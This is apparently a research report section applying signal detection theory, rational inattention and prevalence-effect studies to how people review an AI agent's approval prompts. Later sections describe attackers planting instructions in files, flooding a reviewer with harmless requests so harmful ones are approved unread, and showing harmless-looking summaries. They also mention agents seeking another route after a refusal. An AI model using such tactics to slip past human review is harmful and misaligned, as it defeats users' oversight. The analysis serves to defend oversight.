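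When harm is rare and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, people who move their criterion too little miss fewer harmful cases than an ideal observer would, because their criterion stays too loose. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. People on a medical labelling platform estimated the probability that images showed cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the images. They missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the others. Correcting each person's probabilities using their record on images with known answers raised misses to about 60% and reduced false alarms to about 3%. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates, was about 1.5 before the correction and 1.6 after, so nearly all of the change was in the criterion. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5 who counted both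 errors equally would miss 57%, close to the corrected figure.

Approval prompts are different, because rarity pushes the criterion up while the stakes of a miss pull it down. If people made three quarters of each adjustment, a reviewer in the running example would miss 45% of harmful requests instead of the ideal 56%. But if they made 76% of the adjustment for rarity and 28% of the adjustment for stakes, as in the dots experiment, they would miss about 84%. That figure deserves little weight, because it is extrapolated from odds of three to one to odds of a thousand to one, and from lost points to lost work. It is more plausible that people who adjust more fully for rarity than for stakes will refuse too rarely.

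*Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* compared two groups of observers as the odds changed over time. One group chose between two alternatives case by case, as a person does at an approval prompt, and the other set the cutoff directly. Both groups adjusted too little, but the group that chose case by case fell further short.

### Human oversight of AI as a detection task

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed that researchers analyse human oversight of AI in these terms. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for human oversight in high-risk settings, but Langer and colleagues argue that it works only if the person reliably detects errors, including inaccurate and unfair outputs. Sensitivity is how well the person detects errors. Response bias, their term for what this report calls the criterion, is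 the person's tendency to report an error at a given level of perceived evidence. They give examples of features of the task, the system and the person that could affect either one.

The scheme applies easily to approval prompts. The number of prompts an hour is a feature of the task, how much a prompt reveals about a command's effects is a feature of the system, and familiarity with shell commands is a feature of the person. The scheme's main benefit is that designers have to say which quantity a change is meant to improve. A bright red warning on every deletion may only make people refuse more deletions, harmful and harmless alike. A list of the files to be deleted could help them tell the two apart.

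The proposal is theoretical, so its value depends on whether measuring sensitivity and criterion reveals something that simpler measures miss. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that it does. Studies of AI-assisted decisions usually report how accurate people are and how often they agree with the AI. Two forensic analysts using different support systems could score the same on both measures even if one system led its user to accept weaker evidence, and their errors would then affect different people.

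### How well the model fits approval prompts

The table of ideal reviewers assumes that the harmful and harmless curves are equally wide. The best test of this assumption comes from professional airport screeners. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) had 31 screeners inspect images of bags, first deciding as usual and then being readier to call for a search. If the curves were equally wide, d′ would have stayed the same, but it fell when the screeners lowered their criterion. A second experiment, in which 124 screeners rated their confidence, also indicated unequal widths. The results of both experiments fit a model in which the harmful curve is 1.7 to 2 times as wide as the harmless one. Sterchi and colleagues suggest that the harmful curve is wider because some prohibited items are much harder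 to spot than others.

Harmful agent requests probably vary at least as much. A command to delete the user's home folder is obviously harmful, while a `cargo build` with a tampered package looks ordinary. This variation changes the predictions for very rare harms. Suppose the harmful curve is 1.7 times as wide as the harmless one, and the reviewer can still pick the harmful request out of a pair 92% of the time. The ideal miss rate is then about 41% at a base rate of 0.1% and 61% at 0.01%, compared with 56% and 90% in the table. The miss rate still rises as harm becomes rarer, but more slowly, because some harmful requests are obvious enough to be refused even under a strict criterion. The extra width also distorts d′. The usual formula would give the same reviewer a d′ of about 2.2 with the criterion suited to a 1% base rate and 2.9 with the one suited to 0.01%, so a reviewer who only became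 more reluctant to refuse would seem to have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

A single scale of evidence can represent different kinds of clue, such as the command, the folder it touches and the wording of the original task. An ideal reviewer could combine them into one likelihood ratio, and the rule for refusing would be the same. Real people may use separate checks, such as refusing anything that touches a password file, in which case no single criterion describes their decisions. The scale also fails when the prompt contains no clue, as with the tampered `cargo build`. If 30% of harmful requests were like this, a reviewer who approved ordinary-looking builds could never catch more than 70% of harmful requests, however skilled they were on the rest.

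The theory also assumes that everyone agrees which requests are harmful. Langer and colleagues point out that a study of unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses their example of an AI system that selects job candidates. If it invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which may be unfair by the standard of the company that built the system. The person overseeing the system may disagree, and it is unclear whether they must follow the company's standard.

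Approval prompts raise the same question. The definition of a harmful action used here depends on what the user would refuse, but an employer may disagree with the user. Suppose an employee refuses 90% of the requests they would consider harmful and 5% of the rest, which gives a d′ of 2.9. The company's security team then runs a test in which a third of the "harmful" requests are ones the employee thinks are fine, such as uploading code to a convenient outside service. The employee's measured hit rate drops to 62% and d′ to 1.9, although the employee understands the requests as well as before. Training in how to read commands would not close that gap, but a clear company policy might.

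A person's own standard can drift too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items that varied along a continuous range. When one category became rarer and nobody told participants whether they were right, they began to include items they would earlier have left out. Later studies found that feedback reversed the effect, and when people had to search a scene, withholding feedback did not reliably widen the category. Most users get no feedback after refusing a request, because an action that never ran leaves no evidence of whether it would have done harm. So a user whose agent becomes safer could start refusing requests they once thought harmless, and a rising refusal rate would then reflect a change in the user's idea of harm.

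## When approving without reading is rational

The reviewers in the signal detection tables read every prompt, and the tables counted only the losses from their mistakes. If the time spent reading is also counted as a loss, a reviewer who expects almost every request to be harmless may do better to approve without reading.

### The reading threshold

Let *L* be the loss from approving a harmful action, *C* the cost of refusing a harmless one and *T* the time it takes to read a prompt, all in minutes. Someone who approves unread loses *pL* per prompt on average. Someone who reads, with hit rate *H* and false alarm rate *F*, loses *p*(1 − *H*)*L* to misses and (1 − *p*)*FC* to false alarms, and spends *T* as well. Subtracting one total from the other shows that reading pays when

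*pHL* − (1 − *p*)*FC* > *T*.

The left side is the harm that reading prevents, minus the work that false alarms waste. In the running example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and the best criterion for a base rate of 0.1% has a hit rate of 44.0% and a false alarm rate of 1.57%. The calculation per prompt is:

- Harm prevented: 0.001 × 0.440 × 100 minutes = 0.0440 minutes, or 2.6 seconds.
- Work wasted on false alarms: 0.999 × 0.0157 × 1 minute = 0.0157 minutes, or 0.9 seconds.
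- Net saving: 1.7 seconds, for 20 seconds of reading.

Over 1,000 prompts, the reviewer spends five and a half hours reading and saves 28 minutes. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would lose time by reading, because reading a prompt takes 20 seconds and approving it unread loses only 6 seconds on average.

Finding the base rate at which reading becomes worthwhile takes some trial and error, because the best criterion changes with *p*. At 1 in 175, β is 1.74 and the best criterion is 1.28, which gives a hit rate of 76.5% and a false alarm rate of 10.1%. On average, reading then prevents 0.437 minutes of harm and wastes 0.100 minutes on false alarms. The net saving is 20.2 seconds, slightly more than the time reading takes. If *p* is fixed at 1 in 1,000, reading becomes worthwhile once the loss from a miss exceeds about nine and a half hours. The table gives the savings at other base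 rates, with a loss of 100 minutes.

| Base rate *p* | Average loss if approved unread | Average loss after reading | Saving from 20 seconds of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 seconds | 19 seconds | 41 seconds |
| 0.5% | 30 seconds | 13 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 0.1% | 6 seconds | 4.3 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 0.01% | 0.6 seconds | 0.57 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

Reading also stops being worthwhile once more than about 6% of requests are harmful. Refusing everything unread then has the lowest expected loss, because a needless refusal wastes only a minute. In practice, nobody would keep using such an agent.

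The threshold applies separately to each kind of request that a person can recognise at a glance. Suppose again that the harmful request is one of 100 deletions and that the other 900 prompts are for test runs. Reading the deletions takes 33 minutes and cuts the expected loss from 100 minutes to 32, so it is worthwhile. Reading the test runs would take five hours and prevent no loss. It is therefore sensible to read the deletions and click through the rest, though an observer who saw 90% of prompts approved without a pause could easily mistake this for carelessness.

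Twenty seconds may understate the burden of reading a request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must pursue their own goal while judging whether the agent's steps are accurate and safe, and whether they are likely to have bad consequences. Each prompt interrupts the user's own work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a finite budget. If so, reading a routine request leaves less attention for a later, riskier one.

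Reading also doesn't help if the prompt contains no evidence that the action is harmful. Of the 290 file-access incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected, user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, such as a request to run `python3 setup.py` with no indication of what the script would do. Some reports fall into both groups. Someone who correctly decides to approve without reading will still occasionally suffer a loss, and only people who suffered one had anything to report, so we can't conclude from these incidents that the 80 users chose badly.

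### Why the best amount of attention can be zero

Glancing at a prompt gives much less than a proportional share of the benefit of reading it fully. Suppose evidence builds up steadily, so that d′ grows with the square root of reading time and reaches 2 after 20 seconds. The savings in the running example would then be as follows.

| Reading time | Sensitivity d′ | Saving per prompt |
|---|---|---|
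| 5 seconds | 1 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 1.7 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 3 | 3.9 seconds |

The first quarter of the reading time takes as much effort as any other quarter but brings less than a twentieth of the benefit. The evidence has to raise the odds of harm tenfold to change the decision, and with a d′ of 1, fewer than 4% of harmful requests look that bad. Reading is only useful if it can change the decision, and a glance almost always ends in the approval the person would have given anyway.

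Economists have a general theory of this choice, called rational inattention. It assumes that people can't process all the information available to them but can choose which pieces to attend to (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021, *Rational Inattention*). Christopher Sims introduced the approach and measured attention with Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A common unit of entropy is the nat, which is the information in about 1.4 yes-or-no questions whose two answers are equally likely. Each nat by which a person reduces their uncertainty counts as a loss of λ minutes.

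Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* applies rational inattention to a choice between separate actions, such as approving and refusing. The decision maker chooses how much to learn and what to learn about, then chooses an action. The chance of choosing an action rises with its true payoff and with a weight that reflects how good it seemed beforehand. If that weight is zero, the person never chooses the action, however good it is in the case at hand. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) shows that, in general, a rationally inattentive person in this model considers only some of the available actions.

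For approvals, that means a person can stop considering refusal altogether. Dean (2022) gives a test for this in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*. For each possible state of the world, the test divides *e*^(payoff/λ) for an action the person never chooses by the same quantity for the action they do choose. It then averages these ratios, weighting each by the probability of its state. Ignoring the unchosen action is optimal if the average is 1 or less.

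Approving a harmful request pays −*L* and refusing it pays 0, so the ratio for refusing over approving is *e*^(*L*/λ). Approving a harmless request pays 0 and refusing it pays −*C*, so the ratio is *e*^(−*C*/λ). Always approving is therefore optimal when

*p* · *e*^(*L*/λ) + (1 − *p*) · *e*^(−*C*/λ) ≤ 1.

With the running example's numbers, this holds when attention takes about 28 minutes per nat or more. At 28, the two terms are 0.036 and 0.964, which sum to about 1. At 20, the sum is 1.10, so some reading is worthwhile.

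In this model, a reviewer who needs 20 minutes per nat of information does best to read until the chance of harm either falls to 0.033%, and then approve, or rises to 4.9%, and then refuse. These stopping points help explain the cutoff because they depend on reading time and the losses from wrong decisions, not on the base rate. The reviewer refuses 1.4% of prompts if the base rate is 0.1%, and 0.35% if it is 0.05%. Below 0.033%, the chance of harm is already low enough to approve, so the reviewer approves everything without reading, although harmful requests still occur. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) analyzes a similar choice between two actions and finds the same cutoff for a broader family of attention costs. The higher these costs, the sooner the person stops considering the less likely action.

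Estimating λ is harder than solving the inequality, because the reading time needed per nat depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, there is so little uncertainty to remove that a full 20-second reading with a d′ of 2 supplies only about 0.002 nats. That is roughly 170 minutes per nat, six times the level at which always approving becomes optimal. If half of all requests were harmful, the same reading would supply 0.34 nats, or about one minute per nat. Someone who used one minute for λ would conclude that a reviewer should do some reading at any base rate that could matter.

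The conflict arises because the theory's entropy cost falls as harm becomes rarer. Matějka and McKay explain that this cost is proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions a person would need to ask. At a base rate of 0.1%, 1,000 prompts contain only about 11 questions' worth of uncertainty. A reviewer could get near that figure by asking about large batches at once, such as whether anything in the first 500 is harmful. But an agent's requests arrive one at a time and hold up its work, and each takes about as long to read whether harm is rare or common. A fixed reading time is therefore the more realistic assumption here, and it makes a stronger case for approving without reading than entropy costs do.

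### Do people allocate attention this way?

Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the theory on students at New York University and Columbia. Participants looked at a screen of 100 red and blue balls and had to judge, for example, whether 49 or 51 were red. With no time limit, anyone willing to count could get every answer right, but few did. People were more accurate when a correct answer earned a bigger chance of a prize, and 81% of them showed no significant departure from the pattern that any theory of costly attention requires. However, participants responded less strongly to the rewards than entropy costs predict. In a separate experiment, one answer was up to 85% likely before participants looked, and Dean and Neligh found little sign that people ignored these odds.

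This is good evidence that people direct their attention to where it is useful, but 85% is far below 99.9%, and the students were told the odds.

Matějka and McKay showed that adding an option can make a person more likely to pick one of the existing options, because the new option gives them a reason to learn something that turns out to favor the old one. Dean and Neligh found this effect in another laboratory experiment. Something similar could happen with approval prompts. A user who wants to steer how an agent works has a reason to read its proposals apart from the risk of harm, and may catch a harmful request along the way. The threshold of 1 in 175 leaves out the benefit of steering, so it is too high for such a user.

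### Herley's argument about security advice

Computer security had a version of this argument years before anyone approved an AI agent's actions. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that people choose weak passwords, ignore warnings and don't check web addresses because following security advice would burden them more than the attacks do. The usual explanations were laziness and ignorance.

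Suppose a fraction *p* of users suffer a harm *H* from some attack each year, and a piece of advice lowers that fraction by Δ*p*. The advice is worth following only if its yearly burden on each user is less than Δ*p* × *H*. (Herley's *H* is a harm, not a hit rate.) If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, even advice that stops the attack completely must take less than one second a day to be worth following.

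Most security advice fails this test by a wide margin. In Herley's figures, 0.37% of users a year fell for phishing, in which criminals lure people to fake websites to steal their passwords. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss was 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Browser warnings about faulty security certificates did even worse, because Herley found no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm.

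Herley blamed two errors by security experts. They treated users' time as free, although one hour from every American adult online was worth about $2.6 billion at twice the minimum wage. They also argued from the worst-case harm, while users care about the average. If one user in 1,000 suffers a harm, the worst case is 1,000 times as bad as the average. Herley concluded that it may be impossible to design worthwhile advice against very rare attacks, but he also wrote that much of the advice is beneficial and that he was not encouraging users to ignore it.

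The reading threshold has the same structure, with a prompt in place of a year. In the running example, the 20 seconds of reading costs more than three times the whole average loss it is meant to prevent. The argument for approving unread needs four premises:

1. The reviewer knows roughly how often requests are harmful.
2. The reviewer bears the loss when a harmful request gets through.
3. The average loss is modest, even with the worst cases included.
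4. Requests are harmful equally often whether or not the reviewer reads them.

Where these premises hold, approving without reading is a sound decision. A person may also approve unread out of habituation, and a single click looks the same either way, so the premises help judge whether the policy is sound but don't explain why a person followed it.

### Knowing the base rate

Most users can estimate the base rate only from their own experience. Suppose someone has carefully read 300 prompts and found nothing harmful. If the true base rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 clean prompts rule out base rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. More generally, the rule of three states that after *n* cases without a bad event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*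 (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with some procedure.

A run of 300 clean prompts doesn't justify a decision to stop reading, because the upper limit on the base rate is still 1%, well above the reading threshold of 1 in 175. Bringing the limit down to the threshold takes 525 clean prompts, or almost three hours of reading, if the reviewer recognises every harmful request. A reviewer who catches 44% of them needs about 1,200.

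Prompts approved unread don't count towards *n*. They provide evidence only about damage the user would notice afterwards. Users usually notice a deleted folder, but they may not discover for months, if ever, that a password was sent to a stranger. A user who has approved 5,000 prompts unread without noticing trouble has therefore learned something about obvious failures but almost nothing about hidden ones.

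A good objection to this use of the rule is that a decision about average losses should use the average rate, whereas the upper limit is the highest rate the evidence doesn't exclude. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits in decisions to be conservative can backfire, and recommends starting from what is already known about the rate. It also warns that starting assumptions meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice.

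Approval prompts illustrate both warnings. Suppose a user has read 100 prompts, all of them harmless. If they began by treating every base rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, their average estimate is now 1 harmful prompt in 102, and they should keep reading. If they began with the Jeffreys prior, another common way to express ignorance, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, the estimate is 1 in 202, and they should stop. If they began with evidence equivalent to one harmful request in 1,000 prompts from similar agents, the estimate is 1 in 1,100, and they had no reason to read any of the prompts. So whether the first premise holds depends mostly on evidence from other people's prompts, which is scarce.

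Personal experience can also lead people to underestimate rare dangers. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared people who read a description of the odds with people who learned them by sampling outcomes. Those who sampled acted as though rare events were less likely than they were, partly because they took small samples. If 1% of an agent's requests are harmful, a user has a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 50. A user who then stops reading may underestimate the risk for a long time, because they no longer see the requests that would correct them. This is a reason to read more than the threshold recommends while the agent or task is new, since what the user learns then will guide thousands of later decisions.

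### Who bears the loss

Herley's users were rational partly because they did not bear most of the losses. American banks refunded nearly all the money stolen from online accounts, and federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Herley applied the term mainly to the time that attacks and security advice take from everyone else.

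An employee who supervises a coding agent is in a similar position. Suppose a miss would cost the company 1,000 minutes, including 100 that the employee would spend helping with the repair. Reading takes 20 seconds of effort. At a base rate of 0.1%, it saves the employee 1.7 seconds on average, as in the running example, but it saves 41 seconds if the whole loss counts. The employee is therefore better off approving without reading, even though the company would be better off if the employee read.

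The time pressure also comes from the employer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that they sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. If an employer sets tight deadlines and relies on staff to check every prompt, the two demands compete for the same time. The employer can count review as work and allow time for it, accept that staff will approve some harmful actions, or block dangerous actions outright and stop asking for approval.

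Harm to third parties is harder to deal with, because neither the reviewer nor the company bears it. If an agent uploads a file of customer records to a public address, most of the damage may fall on the customers. Counting only the reviewer's and employer's losses can then favor approving without reading, even when counting everyone's losses would not. Herley's test adds up costs and benefits over the whole population, so by that standard a reviewer should include the customers' losses in *L*.

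Software companies can also impose externalities on users. A company that adds a prompt loses none of the 20 seconds each user spends on it. If the prompt also shifts the blame for an accident from the company to the user who clicked "yes", the company has a reason to add prompts that fail Herley's test. A user who approves those prompts unread saves time that reading them would waste.

### Losses that can't be undone

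The formula depends on the average loss from a harmful action, which can be even harder to know than the base rate because a few disasters can dominate it. Suppose 999 in 1,000 harmful actions each lose 100 minutes of work, and the other loses nearly four years of full-time work. The average loss is then about 567 minutes, which is just enough to make reading worthwhile at a base rate of 0.1%. Nobody could learn this from experience, because at that base rate the four-year loss comes up once in a million prompts.

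Herley's warning against treating the worst case as typical does not solve this problem, because the average harm still has to include the worst case. The losses in Herley's examples had natural limits, such as a bank refund and ten hours of cleaning up, but the damage from an agent that can write to a company's live database has no such limit.

Averages can also understate how much a loss matters to the person who suffers it. A certain loss of one hour and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 hours have the same average, but losing 1,000 hours could end a small business. People pay more for insurance against ruinous losses than they get back in claims on average, and it is just as reasonable to spend more time reading than the average loss would justify.

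The best reply is that irreversible actions are rare, and some of them can be recognised. At Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%, they would be 80 of the running example's 10,000 actions, and reading all 80 would take less than half an hour. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that vendors show in the prompt how recoverable an action is, so that users know which requests are worth reading. The reply works less well for actions that look reversible but aren't. An edit to a file is normally easy to undo, but it may be permanent if the file was unsaved and had no backup.

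### When the base rate responds to reading

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but an attacker may try more often when nobody is checking. Game theorists study this situation with inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

In a simple version, an attacker chooses whether to make a request harmful, for example by planting instructions in a file, and the reviewer chooses whether to read the request. Assume that reading always exposes an attack and never raises a false alarm. If an attack succeeds, the attacker gains *G* and the reviewer loses *L*. If it is exposed, the attacker loses *K*, perhaps because the file is reported and removed.

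| | Attacker attacks | Attacker holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer reads** | Reviewer loses *T*, attacker loses *K* | Reviewer loses *T* |
| **Reviewer approves unread** | Reviewer loses *L*, attacker gains *G* | No loss or gain |

If *T* is smaller than *L*, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the reviewer never reads, the attacker always attacks, and then reading pays. If the reviewer always reads, the attacker gives up, and then reading is a waste. In equilibrium, each side acts at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent:

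- The reviewer is indifferent when the probability of attack *a* satisfies *aL* = *T*, so *a* = *T*/*L*.
- The attacker is indifferent when the probability of reading *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)*G* = *rK*, so *r* = *G*/(*G* + *K*).

With the running example's 20 seconds and 100 minutes, the attacker attacks in one request in 300. If the attacker loses nine times as much from being exposed as it would gain from success, the reviewer reads 10% of prompts. If the reviewer is imperfect, with a d′ of 2, both rates change, and attacks settle at the reading threshold of about 1 in 175. Always approving without reading is therefore not a stable policy against an attacker who notices it, because the attacker will attack more often until reading is worthwhile.

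The reviewer's reading rate depends only on the attacker's gains and penalties, while the attack rate depends on *T* and the reviewer's loss from a miss. If a faster way to read prompts halves *T*, attacks fall by half. If the loss from a miss grows tenfold, attacks fall to a tenth. The reading rate stays the same in both cases.

The game fits some attackers better than others. Planting text on a web page takes almost no effort, and an anonymous author who is found out may lose almost nothing. If *K* is close to zero, no amount of imperfect reading will deter attacks, though it will still stop some of them. The author of a poisoned package also doesn't watch any one user, and responds instead to how many people read on average. One person's extra reading therefore hardly changes their own chance of being attacked, while everyone benefits a little from the deterrence. This gives reading an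 externality too, and each user does less of it than would be best for all of them.

A cleverer attacker can lower the base rate. If planted instructions can make an agent send 500 harmless requests for each harmful one, the harmful share falls to 0.2%, and a reviewer who follows the reading threshold approves them all without reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind's work on traps for agents anticipates attacks meant to cause approval fatigue, and others that show the reviewer harmless-looking summaries. A reviewer can guard against flooding by treating an unexplained run of prompts as a warning sign, or by reading a random sample of requests whatever the apparent base rate.

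The game doesn't describe honest mistakes, because an agent that picks the wrong job to delete would do so however carefully the user checks. Planted instructions played a part in only a few of the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected. For honest mistakes the fourth premise mostly holds, so the original calculation still applies.

Even there, reading can lower the base rate a little. A user who refuses a request and explains why may help the agent avoid the next mistake, and a user who sees the same overreach three times can write a rule against it. But the agent may misunderstand the reason for a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path after a denial, which is helpful if the user objected to one particular permission but feels like overreach if they objected to the whole idea. In the second case, refusing one harmful request may lead to another, worded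 differently, that the user also has to read.

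## The prevalence effect

As harmful requests become rarer, even an ideal reviewer misses a larger share of them. Psychologists find the same pattern when people search pictures for targets, and call it the prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of pictures that contain a target, which corresponds to the base rate of harmful requests among approval prompts.

### Misses in the laboratory, the clinic and a phone game

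The best-known demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). People judged whether displays that somewhat resembled X-rayed bags contained a tool. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* describes a replication with virtual bags assembled from real X-ray images. People searching for guns and knives missed 18% of them at 50% prevalence and 40% at 1%.

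It is harder to test whether professionals do the same at work, because researchers can't make cancer common among a clinic's patients. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the mammograms were added so slowly that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists shared the cases, and none reported recognising one as planted. Nine months after the last case, six of the fourteen read all 100 in a single session, at a prevalence of 50%.

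The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. In the session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Besides prevalence, the settings differed in that readers in the session knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated than in the clinic, which would tend to increase misses in the session.

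The false alarm rate was 27% in the session and 20% in the clinic. These figures give a d′ of about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic, so a stricter criterion may not be the whole explanation. If only the criterion had changed, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic. But the clinical false alarm rate is based on only 50 healthy cases, 10 of them false alarms, and with five fewer false alarms d′ would have been the same in both settings.

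Some medical studies have found no rise in misses. A 2003 laboratory study of radiologists found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy, although its researchers later found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted as expected under a stricter criterion. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect even in novices, perhaps because the task was easy and people made few errors.

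Nearly all these experiments used a prevalence of 1% or more, because testing rarer targets takes an enormous number of searches. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect X-rayed luggage for contraband. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports results from about 200 million searches. Of 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

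In the running example, harmful requests make up 0.1% of prompts, which is within the game's rarest band. But the game's figures are for individual items, while the 0.1% covers harmful requests of every kind, so a reviewer who might face a deleted branch, a leaked password or a tampered package will see each of them less often than one prompt in 1,000. Also, Mitroff and Biggs used an existing game, so its rarest items may have been harder to recognise for reasons other than rarity.

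*The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) also found that detection in the phone game followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold fall in frequency lowered detection by about the same amount. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a different relation, in which the change in criterion grew roughly in line with the gap in percentage points between the common and the rare condition. On that relation, going from 1% to 0.1% would hardly matter, since it widens the gap by less than a point. But most of their rare conditions lay between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. The logarithmic relation is the better guide for approval prompts, because it comes from items that were this rare and because the best criterion also depends on the logarithm of the odds.

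### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

Caruso and colleagues found that, compared with a prevalence of around 50%, rare targets moved the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average towards answering "no target". Sensitivity barely changed (0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero). The shift in criterion did not differ significantly between novices and professionals, or between simulated baggage and medical images. The 1.8 figure is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

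A person searching a picture with many objects also has to decide when to give up. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence changes both the criterion for how much an attended object must look like a target before the person accepts it as one, and the quitting threshold, which governs how long they search before answering that no target is there.

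Wolfe and Van Wert put weapons in 98% of the bags to test a simpler idea, that people who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row just get fast and careless. If so, people who nearly always answer "yes" should get fast and careless with that answer. False alarms rose, as the simpler idea predicts, but the "yes" answers didn't speed up. Instead, the rare "no" answers became much slower. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 searches. The criterion and the time taken to answer "no" changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time taken to answer "yes" did not.

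Early stopping matters because a person can't recognise something they never looked at. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that, in eye-tracking studies of radiologists, more than a third of missed cancers were attributed to incomplete searches, in which the reader never looked at the area around the cancer. In that paper, showing people where they had looked didn't improve their performance. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the early-stopping account for dynamic displays, so early stopping may explain the prevalence effect only in some kinds of search.

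### Hasty keypresses

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many people see the rare target but press "no" out of habit before they can stop themselves. They had 20 young adults search for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half of them could press a key during the next search to reverse their previous answer. The table gives the share of tools missed.

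| Displays with a tool | Group with no correction key | Group with the key, before corrections | Group with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At 2% prevalence, people who had a key for correcting their answers caught nearly two thirds of their own misses without being told they had made a mistake. Of all their corrections, 94% fixed a miss. People without the key slowed down after missing a rare tool, which suggests that they often noticed their misses too.

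The error rates alone would not have revealed this. In the group without the key, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.22% to 0.06% as tools became rarer, and d′ comes to about 3.7 at all three prevalences. A pure change of criterion would produce the same pattern, though each false alarm rate rests on fewer than ten errors. So a reviewer who requires stronger evidence and one who responds too soon can have the same error rates.

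This explanation may not account for the whole effect. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% after corrections, and with ten people in each group the experiment could easily have failed to detect a smaller effect of prevalence. The searches were also quick, averaging less than three seconds, whereas Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. If haste were the main cause, slowing people down should help. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* reports a test of this using "speeding tickets", warnings that appeared when people answered "no" too fast. People slowed by about 0.7 seconds but still missed 40% of the weapons at 2% prevalence. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the delay may have been too short, or that people may have spent it waiting to start the search.

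An approval prompt has no real equivalent of the correction key. Someone who realises a second after approving a command that it would delete the wrong folder may be too late to stop it.

### Looking without seeing

Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015) tried to remove early stopping and hasty keypresses in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*. In some of their experiments, objects appeared rapidly one after another and people answered at the end, so nobody could stop early. People looked for a common kind of target and a rare kind, so "yes" and "no" were equally frequent answers and neither could become a habit. They still missed the rare kind more often. Eye tracking in ordinary searches showed that people sometimes looked straight at a rare target and failed to recognise it.

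Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the object that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The prevalence effect vanished, and when there was a target, people often picked it. When Gillies and Kosovicheva then also asked whether the chosen object was a target, the effect came back. People in that experiment evidently had enough evidence to rank the objects correctly but, because targets were rare, decided that the best candidate was probably not a target.

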